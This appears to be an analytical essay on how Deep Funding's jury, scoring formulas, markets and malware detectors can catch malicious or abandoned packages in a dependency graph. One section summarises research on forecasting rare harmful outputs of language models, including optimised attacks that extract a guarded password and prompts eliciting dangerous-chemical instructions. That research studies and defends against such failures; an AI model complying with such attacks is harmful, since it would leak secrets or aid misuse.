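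A clean result in Buterin's illustration would rule out much less, because three in 100 is about 30,000 edges in a million.

At the other extreme, a funder might want 95% confidence that no barred edge exists. The jury would then have to check 5,049 of the 5,314 edges and find every one of them clean, so it would be simpler to check the other 265 as well.

### Sampling packages, pairs or whole lists

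If ten seeds use a barred package, 240 random checks have about a 37% chance of reaching at least one of its ten edges. If forty seeds use it, the chance is 84%.

If each verdict applies only to the edge checked, the jury still stops an expected 4.5% of the package's edges. That share rises to 37%, with no extra checks, if the funder applies a verdict to all of the package's edges.

The jury could also draw packages instead of edges. GG24's organisers expect to pay about 3,000 repositories, or about 2,900 without the seeds. If the jury drew 240 of those at random, each package would have about an 8% chance of a check, however many seeds used it. That nearly doubles the chance for a package with one edge and sharply reduces it for a package with ten. Drawing packages is probably better for finding obscure malware that a single careless project added, while drawing edges is better for finding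 a popular package that has become harmful.

Comparing packages in pairs, as jurors did in the first experiment, covers the graph inefficiently. *deepfunding jury analysis* records 209 comparisons of lower-layer packages, which could have covered 418 different packages but covered only 144, so each package appeared nearly three times on average. Repetition makes a package's weight easier to estimate, but it wastes about two-thirds of the places when the aim is to find barred packages. If five of the roughly 5,000 packages had been barred, a random set of 144 would have included at least one of them about 13% of the time, compared with about 35% for a set of 418.

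GG24's sessions with maintainers covered the lists of perhaps four or five seeds. This was closer to cluster sampling, in which the jury picks a few groups and examines everything in them. A practical advantage of reading a whole list is that the maintainer already knows the project.

When five barred edges are under five different seeds, clustering hardly changes the chance of seeing at least one of them, provided the organisers choose the seeds at random. The results vary far more when the barred edges are under the same seed. Suppose one project depends on all five barred packages. A random draw of edges would include at least one of the five 21% of the time and almost never include them all. A review of four or five whole lists would find all five about 4% or 5% of the time and none otherwise.

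A clean result is also weaker evidence when barred packages tend to occur together, because 240 clean edges from five lists are then closer to five observations than to 240. At the same 95% confidence, five clean lists chosen at random are still compatible with 43 of the 98 seeds having at least one barred dependency.

Contestants in the 2026 contest for dependency weights found that they could learn little from a cluster sample about anything outside it. The organisers had released jury weights for only three of the 83 seeds' lists. Ash added up one model's errors on those three lists, divided by three, and got 0.4014, close to the 0.4007 on the public leaderboard. Anas changed the weights of seeds outside the three, and the score stayed the same. A contestant could have given a barred package any weight under the other 80 seeds without changing the public score, though the final ranking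 was also to use private judgments.

Niemerg's main recommendation in *Lessons from Building Verdict* is that a seed should become eligible for funding only after someone associated with it has completed the evaluation. He proposed this to motivate jurors, but it would also largely solve the coverage problem if the evaluation included a review of the seed's own dependencies. Someone who knows the project would then see every edge, and the review would cover all 98 lists instead of a sample of four or five. The remaining weakness would be the quality of those reviews, since a maintainer who wants the money has an incentive to finish quickly.

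### Forecasting failures that no sample contains

AI developers have a similar problem with rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from real users would contain about a hundred. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent once a model is in wide use. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate a failure's rate without waiting for it to appear in a random sample.

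Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a small version of the problem in which they could check the answers. They fed three small language models random inputs of a precisely defined kind, such as strings of English words, and estimated how often each model's top prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and established the true figures by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find the chosen token even once in most cases.

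One family of methods they tested, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare event is more common, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely as it really is, each hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. These methods still have to find some inputs that cause the event.

The other family of methods extrapolates from the model's internal activity instead of doing that search. Its best method records the model's internal state just before each prediction and splits the state into two parts. It combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, treating the parts as independent. Recombining 65,536 real states this way yields more than four billion artificial ones, enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

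Both families of methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting was unrealistic, because the input tokens were independent of each other and the "failure" was a single token.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more realistic failures, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Their method relies on a model's answers being partly random. A prompt that the model usually refuses might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. This gives every test prompt a graded measure of risk, even if the model never fails during the test.

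They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extending the line shows how high the riskiest prompt is likely to score in a much larger set. Results from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggest that the highest scores will often roughly follow such a line.

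Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two-thirds. The forecast is then that one prompt in 10,000 will reach about 4.6%, and one in 100,000 about 13%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts, none of them above a few per cent, would therefore have warning of a prompt that works about 13% of the time.

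Jones and colleagues tested forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts against sets of up to 90,000. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all the test sizes, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but for risks that range over many orders of magnitude, such a forecast is much better than knowing only that no failure occurred in the test.

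Measuring the elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation, so for most of their experiments Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a more efficient way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered model, and reweighted them as in importance sampling. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They then used the estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, with good results.

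Schwarzer and Niekum found that the straight-line forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in real use. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would usually contain none of these attacks, while a set of 891 would usually contain at least one. When the test contained no attacks, the line described only the ordinary prompts. They saw the same error with real prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that were labelled "toxic". The forecast of how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models they tried.

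To fix this, they retrained the model so that its worst failures fell closer to the line, which reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. A developer can do this because it controls the model, but a funder does not control the packages in its graph.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero. A jury would make a similar mistake if it found nothing in 240 checks and concluded that the graph was clean.

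Parulekar and Liu instead split a rare event into a series of more common steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, might become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. This usually did better than the older extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. The older method could do better when underestimates were penalised much more, because it tended to overestimate. A funder worried about malicious packages would probably want an estimate that errs on the high side.

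### Why a jury's answers do not support such a forecast

For Deep Funding, going from 240 checks to 5,314 edges means extrapolating by a factor of 22, well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. The larger obstacle is that the jury's answers lack two things the method needs.

First, it needs a graded risk score for every case in the test. Jurors grade how useful a package is, which is a poor indicator of how close it is to being barred. The tiny weight of go-bip39 doesn't mean it is dangerous, and xz-utils would have deserved a high weight before its back door was discovered. A line through the ten lowest or ten highest weights would predict more low or high weights, not malice.

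A funder could use a different score. For abandonment, it might use the number of months since a maintainer last answered a bug report, which rises gradually and is easy to collect, though abandoned packages are common enough to estimate their number from an ordinary sample. For malicious packages, it might use an automated scanner's suspicion score, which could indicate how many carelessly disguised attacks to expect. But the line would leave out the rare, patient attacker who writes good code for two years, because that attacker would score like an honest maintainer until the end.

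The second requirement is a stable source of cases. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and they warn that adversaries may change their behaviour in response to the model. Even when Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more effective, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes rose by several orders of magnitude.

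A random sample of edges would meet this requirement on the day of the draw, since the tested and untested edges would belong to the same graph. Four or five lists from whichever maintainers were available for a call would not meet it. The graph also keeps changing after the draw, as attackers add new packages and take over old ones, sometimes for only a few hours, so even a good forecast of the number of malicious packages in March might be badly wrong by the time the money goes out in June.

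Even if a funder overcame both problems and learned that exactly five barred edges remained in the graph, it wouldn't know which five. Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, which is a kind of scrambled code. The probability of any given output is easy to calculate because the outputs behave like random numbers, but finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

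A dependency graph is much easier to search because someone can always read the whole list, but this may take a long time. If the five barred edges are all among the 5,074 that the jury has not checked, and reviewers check those in random order, they will reach the first barred edge after about 850 checks on average and the last after about 4,200.

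## What happens when the jury does see a barred package

Even if one of the 240 checks happens to land on a barred package, the juror still has to recognise that the package is unfit, and the scoring formula then has to turn the juror's answer into a payment of zero. Neither step is currently reliable in Deep Funding.

### What jurors judge

Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*, a web page about the first contest, gives the jurors' question: "Has A or B been more valuable to Ethereum's success?" Jurors then say how many times more valuable. The question does not mention safety. A juror who knows that B steals passwords will presumably choose A, but a juror who has never heard of B may also choose A, and their answers look the same. If B is a popular library with a new back door, the honest answer may even be B, because Ethereum has relied on it for years.

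Jurors agree fairly well about usefulness, at least among dependencies. In the first experiment, 60 pairs of top-level projects received exactly two votes each, and the two jurors chose the same project 63% of the time. On 28 such pairs of lower-layer packages, they agreed 89% of the time. The packages were probably easier to tell apart, since a pair might be a critical library and a minor scripting tool. With only 28 pairs, the true rate of agreement for packages could be anywhere from about 73% to 96%.

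If every pair has a right answer, and each juror independently finds it with probability q, then two jurors agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

On that assumption, agreement of 89% means that each juror is right about 94% of the time, and agreement of 63% means about 76%. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that jurors in the later trial, which covered only top-level projects, disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects should rank higher. That is close to the 37% disagreement on top-level projects in the first experiment, so the disagreement seems to come from the difficulty of ranking good projects, not from jurors becoming less reliable.

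None of these figures measures how often jurors recognise a barred package. Two jurors who both overlooked a back door would still agree, and their agreement would count as a sign of quality.

The multipliers are less reliable than the choices. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports a median multiplier of 5 in the trial, but the weights that best fitted all the answers together implied a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times more valuable than Remix, a tool for writing Ethereum programs in a browser. Once the organisers combined this answer with the others, Solidity ended up with roughly a quarter of all the funding. A multiplier that large could mean either that Solidity matters enormously or that Remix deserves nothing, though the juror presumably meant the first.

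David Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and the market, describes the comparisons as inconsistent and noisy, and says erratic jurors have a disproportionate effect on the weights. Leaving those jurors out may not help. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a team from Bhutan says it scored jurors for consistency and tried dropping those whose choices were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). Its predictions were better with every juror included, probably because there was so little data.

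Jurors also spend little time on each dependency. The median in the first experiment was 1.3 minutes per pair of packages, judging by the gaps between votes. That is long enough to read two descriptions but not to look for hidden code.

### Starting from an AI's draft

Verdict, the app for the GG24 jury, gives jurors more help. For each of the 98 seeds, it shows a short summary that an AI model wrote from the project's README (the introduction its developers publish with the code) and a longer AI research report. Niemerg also gave the model the project's rank in an earlier set of weights, so that the summary's language would suit the project's importance. The app recommends a winner and a multiplier for each pair. Niemerg computed these from the same weights and told the AI model to depart from them less than 10% of the time.

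Jurors liked the summaries, and several made comparisons they might otherwise have skipped. But a summary written to fit a project's existing rank tends to confirm that rank. Agreement between jurors is also weaker evidence when they have all read the same text and seen the same recommendation.

For dependencies, the AI's draft matters more, because it fills in the table that maintainers edit. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, the AI model compared packages on five points:

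- how much of the seed's functionality depends on the package
- what would break without it
- how hard it would be to replace
- how much work it saved the seed's developers
- how much of the relevant task it does itself

A malicious package could do well on every point. Its usage reports come from searches of the seed's code, not the package's code, which is where an attacker puts the malicious code. The model also sees a description of each package from a public catalogue or from the package's own README, which the attacker may have written.

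Maintainers reviewing the table seem to concentrate on the important dependencies. Several said that the AI had correctly identified the top three to five, and one argued for raising two that already ranked second and fourth, because of upcoming work that the AI had no information about. An obscure malicious package with a small weight would be much further down the table.

Another contestant's result in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* is consistent with this. The contestant trained a model to predict how much the jury's final weights differed from the AI's draft, using 45 properties of each package and its seed. A package's rank in the draft contributed about 60% of the model's predictive gain, far more than anything about its code or developers. The contestant had only 162 weights from three seeds to train on, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

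Other parts of Verdict also make jurors less likely to notice bad packages. Jurors comparing seeds can skip any pair they feel unqualified to judge, which is sensible for measuring usefulness but means unfamiliar projects can go unnoticed. Niemerg originally asked jurors to name both the most and least valuable projects. He dropped the question about the least valuable because jurors found it uncomfortable and had to scan the whole list to answer it.

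### Why people miss rare things

Even jurors who are looking for barred packages will probably miss some, because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures loosely modelled on luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

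The effect also appears in professional work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. In a separate session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Some of these misses may happen because people see the target but give the wrong answer by accident. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer. Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues (2007) disagreed in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. They argued that most of the effect occurs because people who rarely see a target demand more evidence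 before they report one. If so, letting jurors change their answers would not help much.

Handling email is closer to reviewing software than searching a picture is. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had volunteers handle 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails.

Barred packages are even rarer in the example, at five of 5,314 edges, or about one in 1,000. GG24 asks each juror to make ten comparisons between seeds. If each juror instead checked ten random dependency edges, fewer than one juror in 100 would see a barred package. The volunteers in these experiments also knew what they were looking for, while Deep Funding's jurors are answering a different question.

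If jurors recognise a share r of the barred packages they see, the share of all barred edges that they stop falls from n/N to

r × n/N

If r is one half, the 4.5% from the random draw drops to 2.3%, and the chance of stopping at least one of the five falls from 21% to about 11%. A clean result is also weaker evidence, because 240 checks with no reported problem are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 130 barred edges in the graph instead of 65.

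The figure of one half is only an illustration. Jurors might recognise nearly every package whose maintainer has announced that it is discontinued, but almost none controlled by an attacker as patient as the one behind xz-utils.

### Measuring the misses

A funder can measure the miss rate by giving jurors some packages it already knows to be unfit, without saying which, and counting how many they report. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Deep Funding would have to exclude the planted packages from payments and from the scores that rank the models.

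A few planted cases give only a rough estimate of the recognition rate. If jurors catch 10 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Narrowing that to within 10 percentage points either way takes nearly 100 cases, which is a lot for a jury that has produced only 240 dependency judgments.

The estimate is still useful when the jury does find something. Suppose it finds two barred packages in 240 random checks, and the planted cases suggest that it recognises half of what it sees. The best estimate of the number of barred edges in the graph is then

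2 / (0.5 × 240/5,314) ≈ 89

Without the correction for missed packages, the estimate would be about 44. Both estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only two finds, but the correction is too large to leave out.

If the organisers add 20 planted cases to 240 real checks, about 8% of what jurors see is unfit, which will probably also make them more alert than usual. The measured recognition rate would therefore be too high for a jury that never sees planted cases. The organisers could keep planting cases to maintain the extra alertness. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

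The results apply only to the kinds of package the organisers plant. Crude copies of popular packages are easy to make, but a check that catches them may not catch a hostile maintainer. Maintainers are also hard to test, because many would notice immediately that a package in the table wasn't one of theirs. Real abandoned dependencies are easier to use, since a typical dependency graph already contains plenty. The organisers could identify some in advance and see whether the maintainer objects.

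### Why the formula cannot give zero

Now suppose the juror recognises the barred package and gives it the lowest possible rating. The trial's contest scored models by their squared log-ratio error. If a juror says that B is worth m times as much as A, and a model gives the two packages weights w_A and w_B, the model's penalty for that comparison is

(ln(w_B / w_A) − ln m)²

The contest averaged this penalty over all the comparisons, and the model with the lowest average won. Because of the logarithm, the penalty depends only on the factor by which a model's ratio is wrong. A ratio three times too high gets the same penalty, (ln 3)² ≈ 1.21, as one three times too low.

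The logarithm also prevents a model from giving a package zero weight, because ln 0 is undefined and the penalty on any comparison that includes the package grows without limit as its weight approaches zero. Jurors could not rate a package as worthless either. In the first experiment, their multipliers ran from 1 to 1,024, so the lowest value they could give a package was about a thousandth of another's.

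A barred package valued at a thousandth of another would still receive money. In the earlier example of Prysm's dependencies, gnark-crypto gets $140, so a package worth 1,000 times less gets 14 cents. The legitimate but very minor go-bip39 gets exactly the same amount, so the same number would stand for both a barred package and a package like go-bip39.

### Two models and one barred edge

Extreme ratings might still help a better model win. Suppose a graph has a single barred edge and two models are competing. Each of the 240 checks compares one edge with a good package, and a juror who sees the barred package says it is worth 1,000 times less.

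On every ordinary edge, Model A is wrong by a factor of 2.8 and Model B by a factor of 3. Model A also rates the barred package equal to the good one, while Model B rates the barred package correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each ordinary edge | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| Penalty on the barred edge | 47.7 | 0 |
| Total if the jury does not check the barred edge | 254 | 290 |
| Total if the jury checks the barred edge and recognises it | 301 | 288 |

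The single bad mistake counts against model A as much as 45 ordinary ones, so A loses if the jury checks the barred edge. But the jury has only a 4.5% chance of checking it, so A wins about 95% of the time. If jurors recognise only half of the barred packages they see, A wins about 98% of the time.

With five barred edges that A rates as good, A wins in about 79% of draws when recognition is perfect and 89% when recognition is one half. When A wins, all five packages are paid as though they were good. When B wins, each still gets a thousandth of a normal payment.

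This outcome depends heavily on how close the models are. If A were wrong by a factor of 2.7 on ordinary edges instead of 2.8, its total including the barred edge would be about 284, and it would win even when the jury caught its mistake. Real errors also vary from edge to edge, so chance would decide some contests between models this similar.

Real models were much less accurate than either A or B. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the contestant Alex chose weights for the trial's 45 repositories to fit 374 of the jurors' comparisons as closely as possible. The average penalty was still 4.22, which corresponds to a typical error by a factor of about 7.8. Hardly any other set of weights could have fit those comparisons better, because the jurors contradicted one another too much.

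At that level, a model would lose about 1,013 points on 240 ordinary checks and only another 43 for rating one barred package as good. A single grave mistake matters less when the jury is noisier. A rival that rated the barred package correctly would still score worse if it were typically off by a factor of more than about 8.2 on ordinary edges.

### GG24's absolute errors

The GG24 contest used a different formula. As Anas explains, the organisers first turn the jurors' comparisons into a set of weights, and a model's score is then the sum of the absolute differences between its weights and the jury's:

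Σ |model's weight − jury's weight|

Some early entrants described the score as a loss on log-ratios instead, perhaps because the organisers do use one in the first step.

With absolute errors, giving a weight of 0.02 to a package that should get nothing adds 0.02 to the total error. The weights in a list sum to 1, so the other packages are then 0.02 short in total, which can add as much as another 0.02. An error of 0.02 is a small part of a typical score, about 2% of the 1.037 that the AI's draft totalled on the three lists with public jury weights. In the two-model example, by comparison, the mistake on the barred edge added nearly a fifth to model A's total.

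Ash gives two real mistakes by one of his models. It gave go-bip39 a weight of 0.07 when the jury gave it 0.0002, and gave gnark-crypto 0.13 when the jury gave it 0.20. Both weights are off by about 0.07, but measured by the squared logarithm of the ratio between the model's weight and the jury's, the first mistake is about 185 times as large as the second.

Absolute error is a sensible measure for a funder who wants to misallocate as few dollars as possible, since giving one package $49 too much does about as much harm as giving another $49 too little. It makes much less sense for a rule that a package must get nothing.

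The absolute formula at least allows a model to give a project zero weight. Omniacs.DAO, a team that used AI chatbots to search for good scores, discovered this by accidentally submitting a seed contest file with the last part missing. The team reports in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that the contest treated the missing weights as zero and that the score was surprisingly good. The team then kept the weights of roughly the first 69 projects in its file and set the rest to zero, which cut its error on the public leaderboard from 0.3626 to 0.3275.

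The team concluded that jurors dislike spreading money over minor projects. Whatever the reason, about 29 projects received zeros because of their place in a file, not because any of them was unfit.

### How one juror's warning gets lost

Turning the jurors' comparisons into weights causes a further problem. Yeung and colleagues chose the Huber loss for GG24's type of market in order to limit the influence of outlying answers. For an error u, measured in logarithms, and a threshold δ, the Huber loss is

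½u² if |u| ≤ δ, and δ(|u| − ½δ) otherwise

The penalty for small errors is still the square of the error, but for large errors it grows only linearly. This protects the weights from a juror who carelessly types 999. But a juror who has noticed malicious code may give the same answer, and that answer's influence would be limited too.

Suppose three jurors compare a barred package with a good one. Two see nothing wrong and call them equal, while the third recognises the problem and says the barred package is worth 1,000 times less. Minimizing squared errors gives the barred package a tenth of the good one's weight. The Huber loss with a threshold of 1, which one contestant used, gives it about 61% of that weight. This loss is designed to limit the influence of outliers, and here the outlier is the juror who recognised the problem.

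In either case the weight is above zero, because the last step computes it from the fitted scores with an exponential function, which never gives zero. In the table for dependencies, a maintainer enters weights directly and can presumably enter a zero, but in GG24 that zero would normally settle only the traders' bets.

A juror's written explanation might be more useful than the number. GG24's committee reads these explanations to decide which judgments to accept, so it would probably notice if a juror wrote that a package steals passwords. But if the committee accepts the judgment, only the number goes into the formula.

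### Mixing models and moving prices

Deep Funding could pay according to a blend of several models instead of a single winner, which might seem to offer some protection against one model's blind spots. If model k has a share a_k of the blend and gives a package the weight w_k, the package's final weight is

a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_K w_K

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every model in the blend gives the package zero. If ten models have equal shares, and nine give a barred package zero while the tenth gives it 0.02, the blend gives it 0.002, which is $1.40 of the $700 available on Prysm's list. Models built for the log-ratio formula never give zero, so a blend of them can't either.

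Taking the median of the models' weights would let a majority exclude a package. Multiplying the weights and taking the tenth root would let a single model exclude one, but then any entrant could exclude an honest project by giving it a weight of zero.

A market price has a similar weakness. Suppose a barred package's token costs 0.2 cents, and a trader knows that the jury will give the package zero. The trader can buy a full set of tokens for a dollar, sell the barred one for 0.2 cents and keep the others, which together will pay back the dollar. The trader earns 0.2% on money they can't use until the round ends. In the dependency market, the profit also depends on the jury evaluating that seed's list. Few people will bother, so the price is likely to stay a little above zero, and the package will receive its share of the funding.

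### Asking a separate question

A better arrangement would ask jurors directly whether a rule of the round bars the package, separately from asking how useful it is. They could answer yes, no or "can't tell". A confirmed yes would set the package's weight to zero whatever the models or the market proposed, and the remaining packages in the list would share its money in proportion to their weights:

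final weight = 0 if the package is barred, and w / (1 − b) otherwise

Here w is the proposed weight, and b is the total weight of the barred packages in the same list. If Prysm's list contained a barred package with a weight of 0.02, the package would lose its $14, and gnark-crypto's payment would rise from $140 to about $143.

In the two-model example, the organisers could then leave the barred edge out of the scoring. Model A would win for being slightly better at judging usefulness, and the barred package would still get nothing if the jury had caught it. But entrants would have no reason to look for barred packages themselves. A market could keep some of that incentive by settling a barred package's token at zero, so that traders who had sold it would profit.

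Simplifying the existing question would not have the same effect. Gasquez suggests asking jurors only which project is better, without a multiplier. The organisers considered this, but *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains that they kept the multiplier because they feared that money would otherwise spread too evenly and reward people who split one project into several repositories. With or without the multiplier, a juror can only rank a barred package below another and can't say that it should get nothing.

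The yes-or-no question should also improve recognition a little, because jurors would know what to look for. But barred packages would still be rare, and a juror who has answered "no" 200 times in a row may stop thinking about the question. Planted cases would help keep jurors attentive. The app should also leave the answer blank instead of filling in "no", or it would repeat the problem with the AI's draft weights.

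A maintainer with 70 dependencies may not want to answer a question about each one. The app could instead ask the maintainer to tick any package that seems unfit. This is much quicker, but an unticked box might mean either that the package is fine or that the maintainer never looked at it.

Jurors will sometimes answer yes by mistake, and because barred packages are so rare, mistaken yes answers could easily outnumber correct ones. If jurors wrongly answer yes for 1% of good packages, 240 checks will produce about 2.4 false alarms. If the graph has five barred edges and jurors recognize half the barred packages they see, the same checks will catch about 0.11 barred packages on average, or one for every 21 false alarms. A yes should therefore stop the payment only after someone else has confirmed it. GG24's committee could do this without much extra work.

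## Directing checks by money, risk and public flags

A better question for jurors helps only on the edges they see, and 240 random checks cover 4.5% of the graph. The jury could find more barred packages with the same effort by concentrating on edges that carry more money or look more suspicious, or by letting traders and the public choose which edges to check. We assume for each method that a confirmed verdict cancels the payment.

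### By money

When auditors check a company's invoices, a few large ones often account for most of the money. In monetary-unit sampling, auditors pick dollars at random instead of invoices, then examine the invoice each dollar belongs to. On any one draw, a $1,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be picked as a $10 invoice.

For Deep Funding, the organisers would draw 240 dollars from the $70,000 that goes to dependencies. If an edge carries v dollars out of a total M, and the organisers make n independent draws, then

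P(the jury sees the edge) = 1 − (1 − v/M)^n

The table compares this with a random draw of edges, and with a mixture of 120 dollars and 120 edges.

| Payment through the edge | 240 random edges | 240 random dollars | 120 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | 4.5% | 38% | 23% |
| $13 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| $5 | 4.5% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 14 cents | 4.5% | 0.05% | 2.3% |

Auditors often sample dollars at a fixed interval from a random starting point. With an interval of about $292, the jury would certainly see any edge worth more than that and would have a 48% chance of seeing a $140 edge.

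Suppose the five barred packages would receive $140, $50, $13, $5 and 14 cents, or about $208 in total. Drawing edges at random stops $9 of this on average, while drawing dollars at random stops $62. When dollars are drawn, a recipient can't avoid detection by splitting a payment, because ten edges of $14 have the same total chance of being drawn as one edge of $140. But each find then stops only $14, unless the jury looks for the rest.

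A clean sample of dollars also limits how much money could have gone to barred packages. After 240 clean draws, the rule of three puts that amount below 1.25% of the total, or $875, at 95% confidence. That could be six packages receiving $140 each or 175 receiving $5 each. A clean sample of edges limits only the number of barred edges, to about 65, which would receive $9,100 if each carried $140.

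Drawing dollars therefore suits a funder who mainly wants to avoid waste, such as large payments to abandoned projects. It is a poor way to find malicious packages, because a package that receives 14 cents can do as much damage as one that receives $140.

GG24's organisers already lean towards checking by money. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, they say they want more judgments on the top repositories because the top ten receive more than the bottom 90. The market prices in the same post don't support this. Foundry, a toolkit for Ethereum developers, had the highest price among the seeds, at 3.3%, so at those prices the top ten could receive at most a third of the money. The organisers have not described drawing dollars at random to choose which repositories to check, in either the trial or GG24.

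### By risk score

A detector is a program that reads a package's code and estimates whether it is malicious. The organisers could run one over the whole graph and have the jury start with the most suspicious packages.

Suppose a detector raises an alert on all five barred packages, and wrongly on 1% of the other 5,309 edges. The jury then gets about 53 false alarms and five real ones, so only 9% of the alerts are right. In general, if a detector catches a share r of the K barred edges and raises false alarms on a share f of the rest,

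share of alerts that are right = rK / (rK + f(N − K))

This is the base-rate problem, in which most alerts are false because barred packages are very rare, even if the detector seldom makes a mistake. But a jury with 240 checks can read all 58 alerts. It would see all five barred packages, compared with an average of 0.2 in a random draw. Jurors would also be less likely to overlook a bad package, since about one alert in 12 would be real, compared with one edge in 1,000 in a random draw.

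Package registries have had much more trouble with detectors. PyPI, the main registry for Python, introduced automatic malware checks in 2020, and its administrators switched them off two years later. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) tested these checks and two other tools in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, published the following year as *Bad Snakes*. The tools flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages. When they scanned every Python file, all three flagged a larger share of popular packages than of malicious ones, probably because popular packages contain far more code.

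The administrators Vu and colleagues interviewed considered even a 0.01% false alarm rate too high. PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week, and an administrator would spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. PyPI already removed about 20 malicious packages a week, which would fill that time at one minute each. A funder would have fewer false alarms to review, because 0.01% of the edges in GG24's graph is less than one edge.

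Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) built a detector with an adjustable threshold and ran it on 91,949 packages published on PyPI over 37 days, of which 216 were malicious. A loose setting caught 180 of these with 781 false alarms, while a strict one caught 92 with 81. *MalGuard* (2025) describes another detector, which raised 144 alerts on 64,348 new PyPI packages. Reviewers confirmed 113 of the alerts, and most of the 31 false alarms were test demonstrations users had uploaded.

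Other detectors use language models. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PyGuard, which combines a language model with a catalogue of typical good and bad behaviour. On a test set of 4,757 packages, PyGuard raised two false alarms and missed 19 malicious packages. SocketAI, which relies on language models alone, raised 161 false alarms. About half of the packages in the test set were malicious, so most alerts from any competent detector would have been correct. If a pool of the same size contained only five barred packages, nearly half of PyGuard's alerts would be false at the same error rates.

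*MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched 120,000 GitHub repositories chosen because their popularity looked artificial. The detector raised 1,553 alerts. Reviewers confirmed 564, rejected 502, and set aside 487 repositories whose documentation said they were for security research, penetration testing or collecting malware. A funder would need a policy on that last group, and an attacker could easily put the same words in a README. The search cost $338. At that rate, scanning the roughly 3,000 repositories in GG24 would cost about $8, less than the average payment through one edge.

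The next table applies each detector's false alarm rate to the 5,309 good edges in the example. The detectors were tested on different collections of packages, so the table is not a fair ranking of them.

| Detector | False alarm rate | False alarms in the example | Malicious packages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI's old checks, on installation scripts | 14.9% | 791 | 59% |
| SocketAI | 6.7% | 357 | 88% |
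| Montaruli and colleagues, loose setting | 0.85% | 45 | 83% |
| MalTotal | 0.42% | 22 | Unknown |
| Montaruli and colleagues, strict setting | 0.09% | 5 | 43% |
| PyGuard | 0.08% | 4 | 99% |
| MalGuard | 0.05% | 3 | Unknown |

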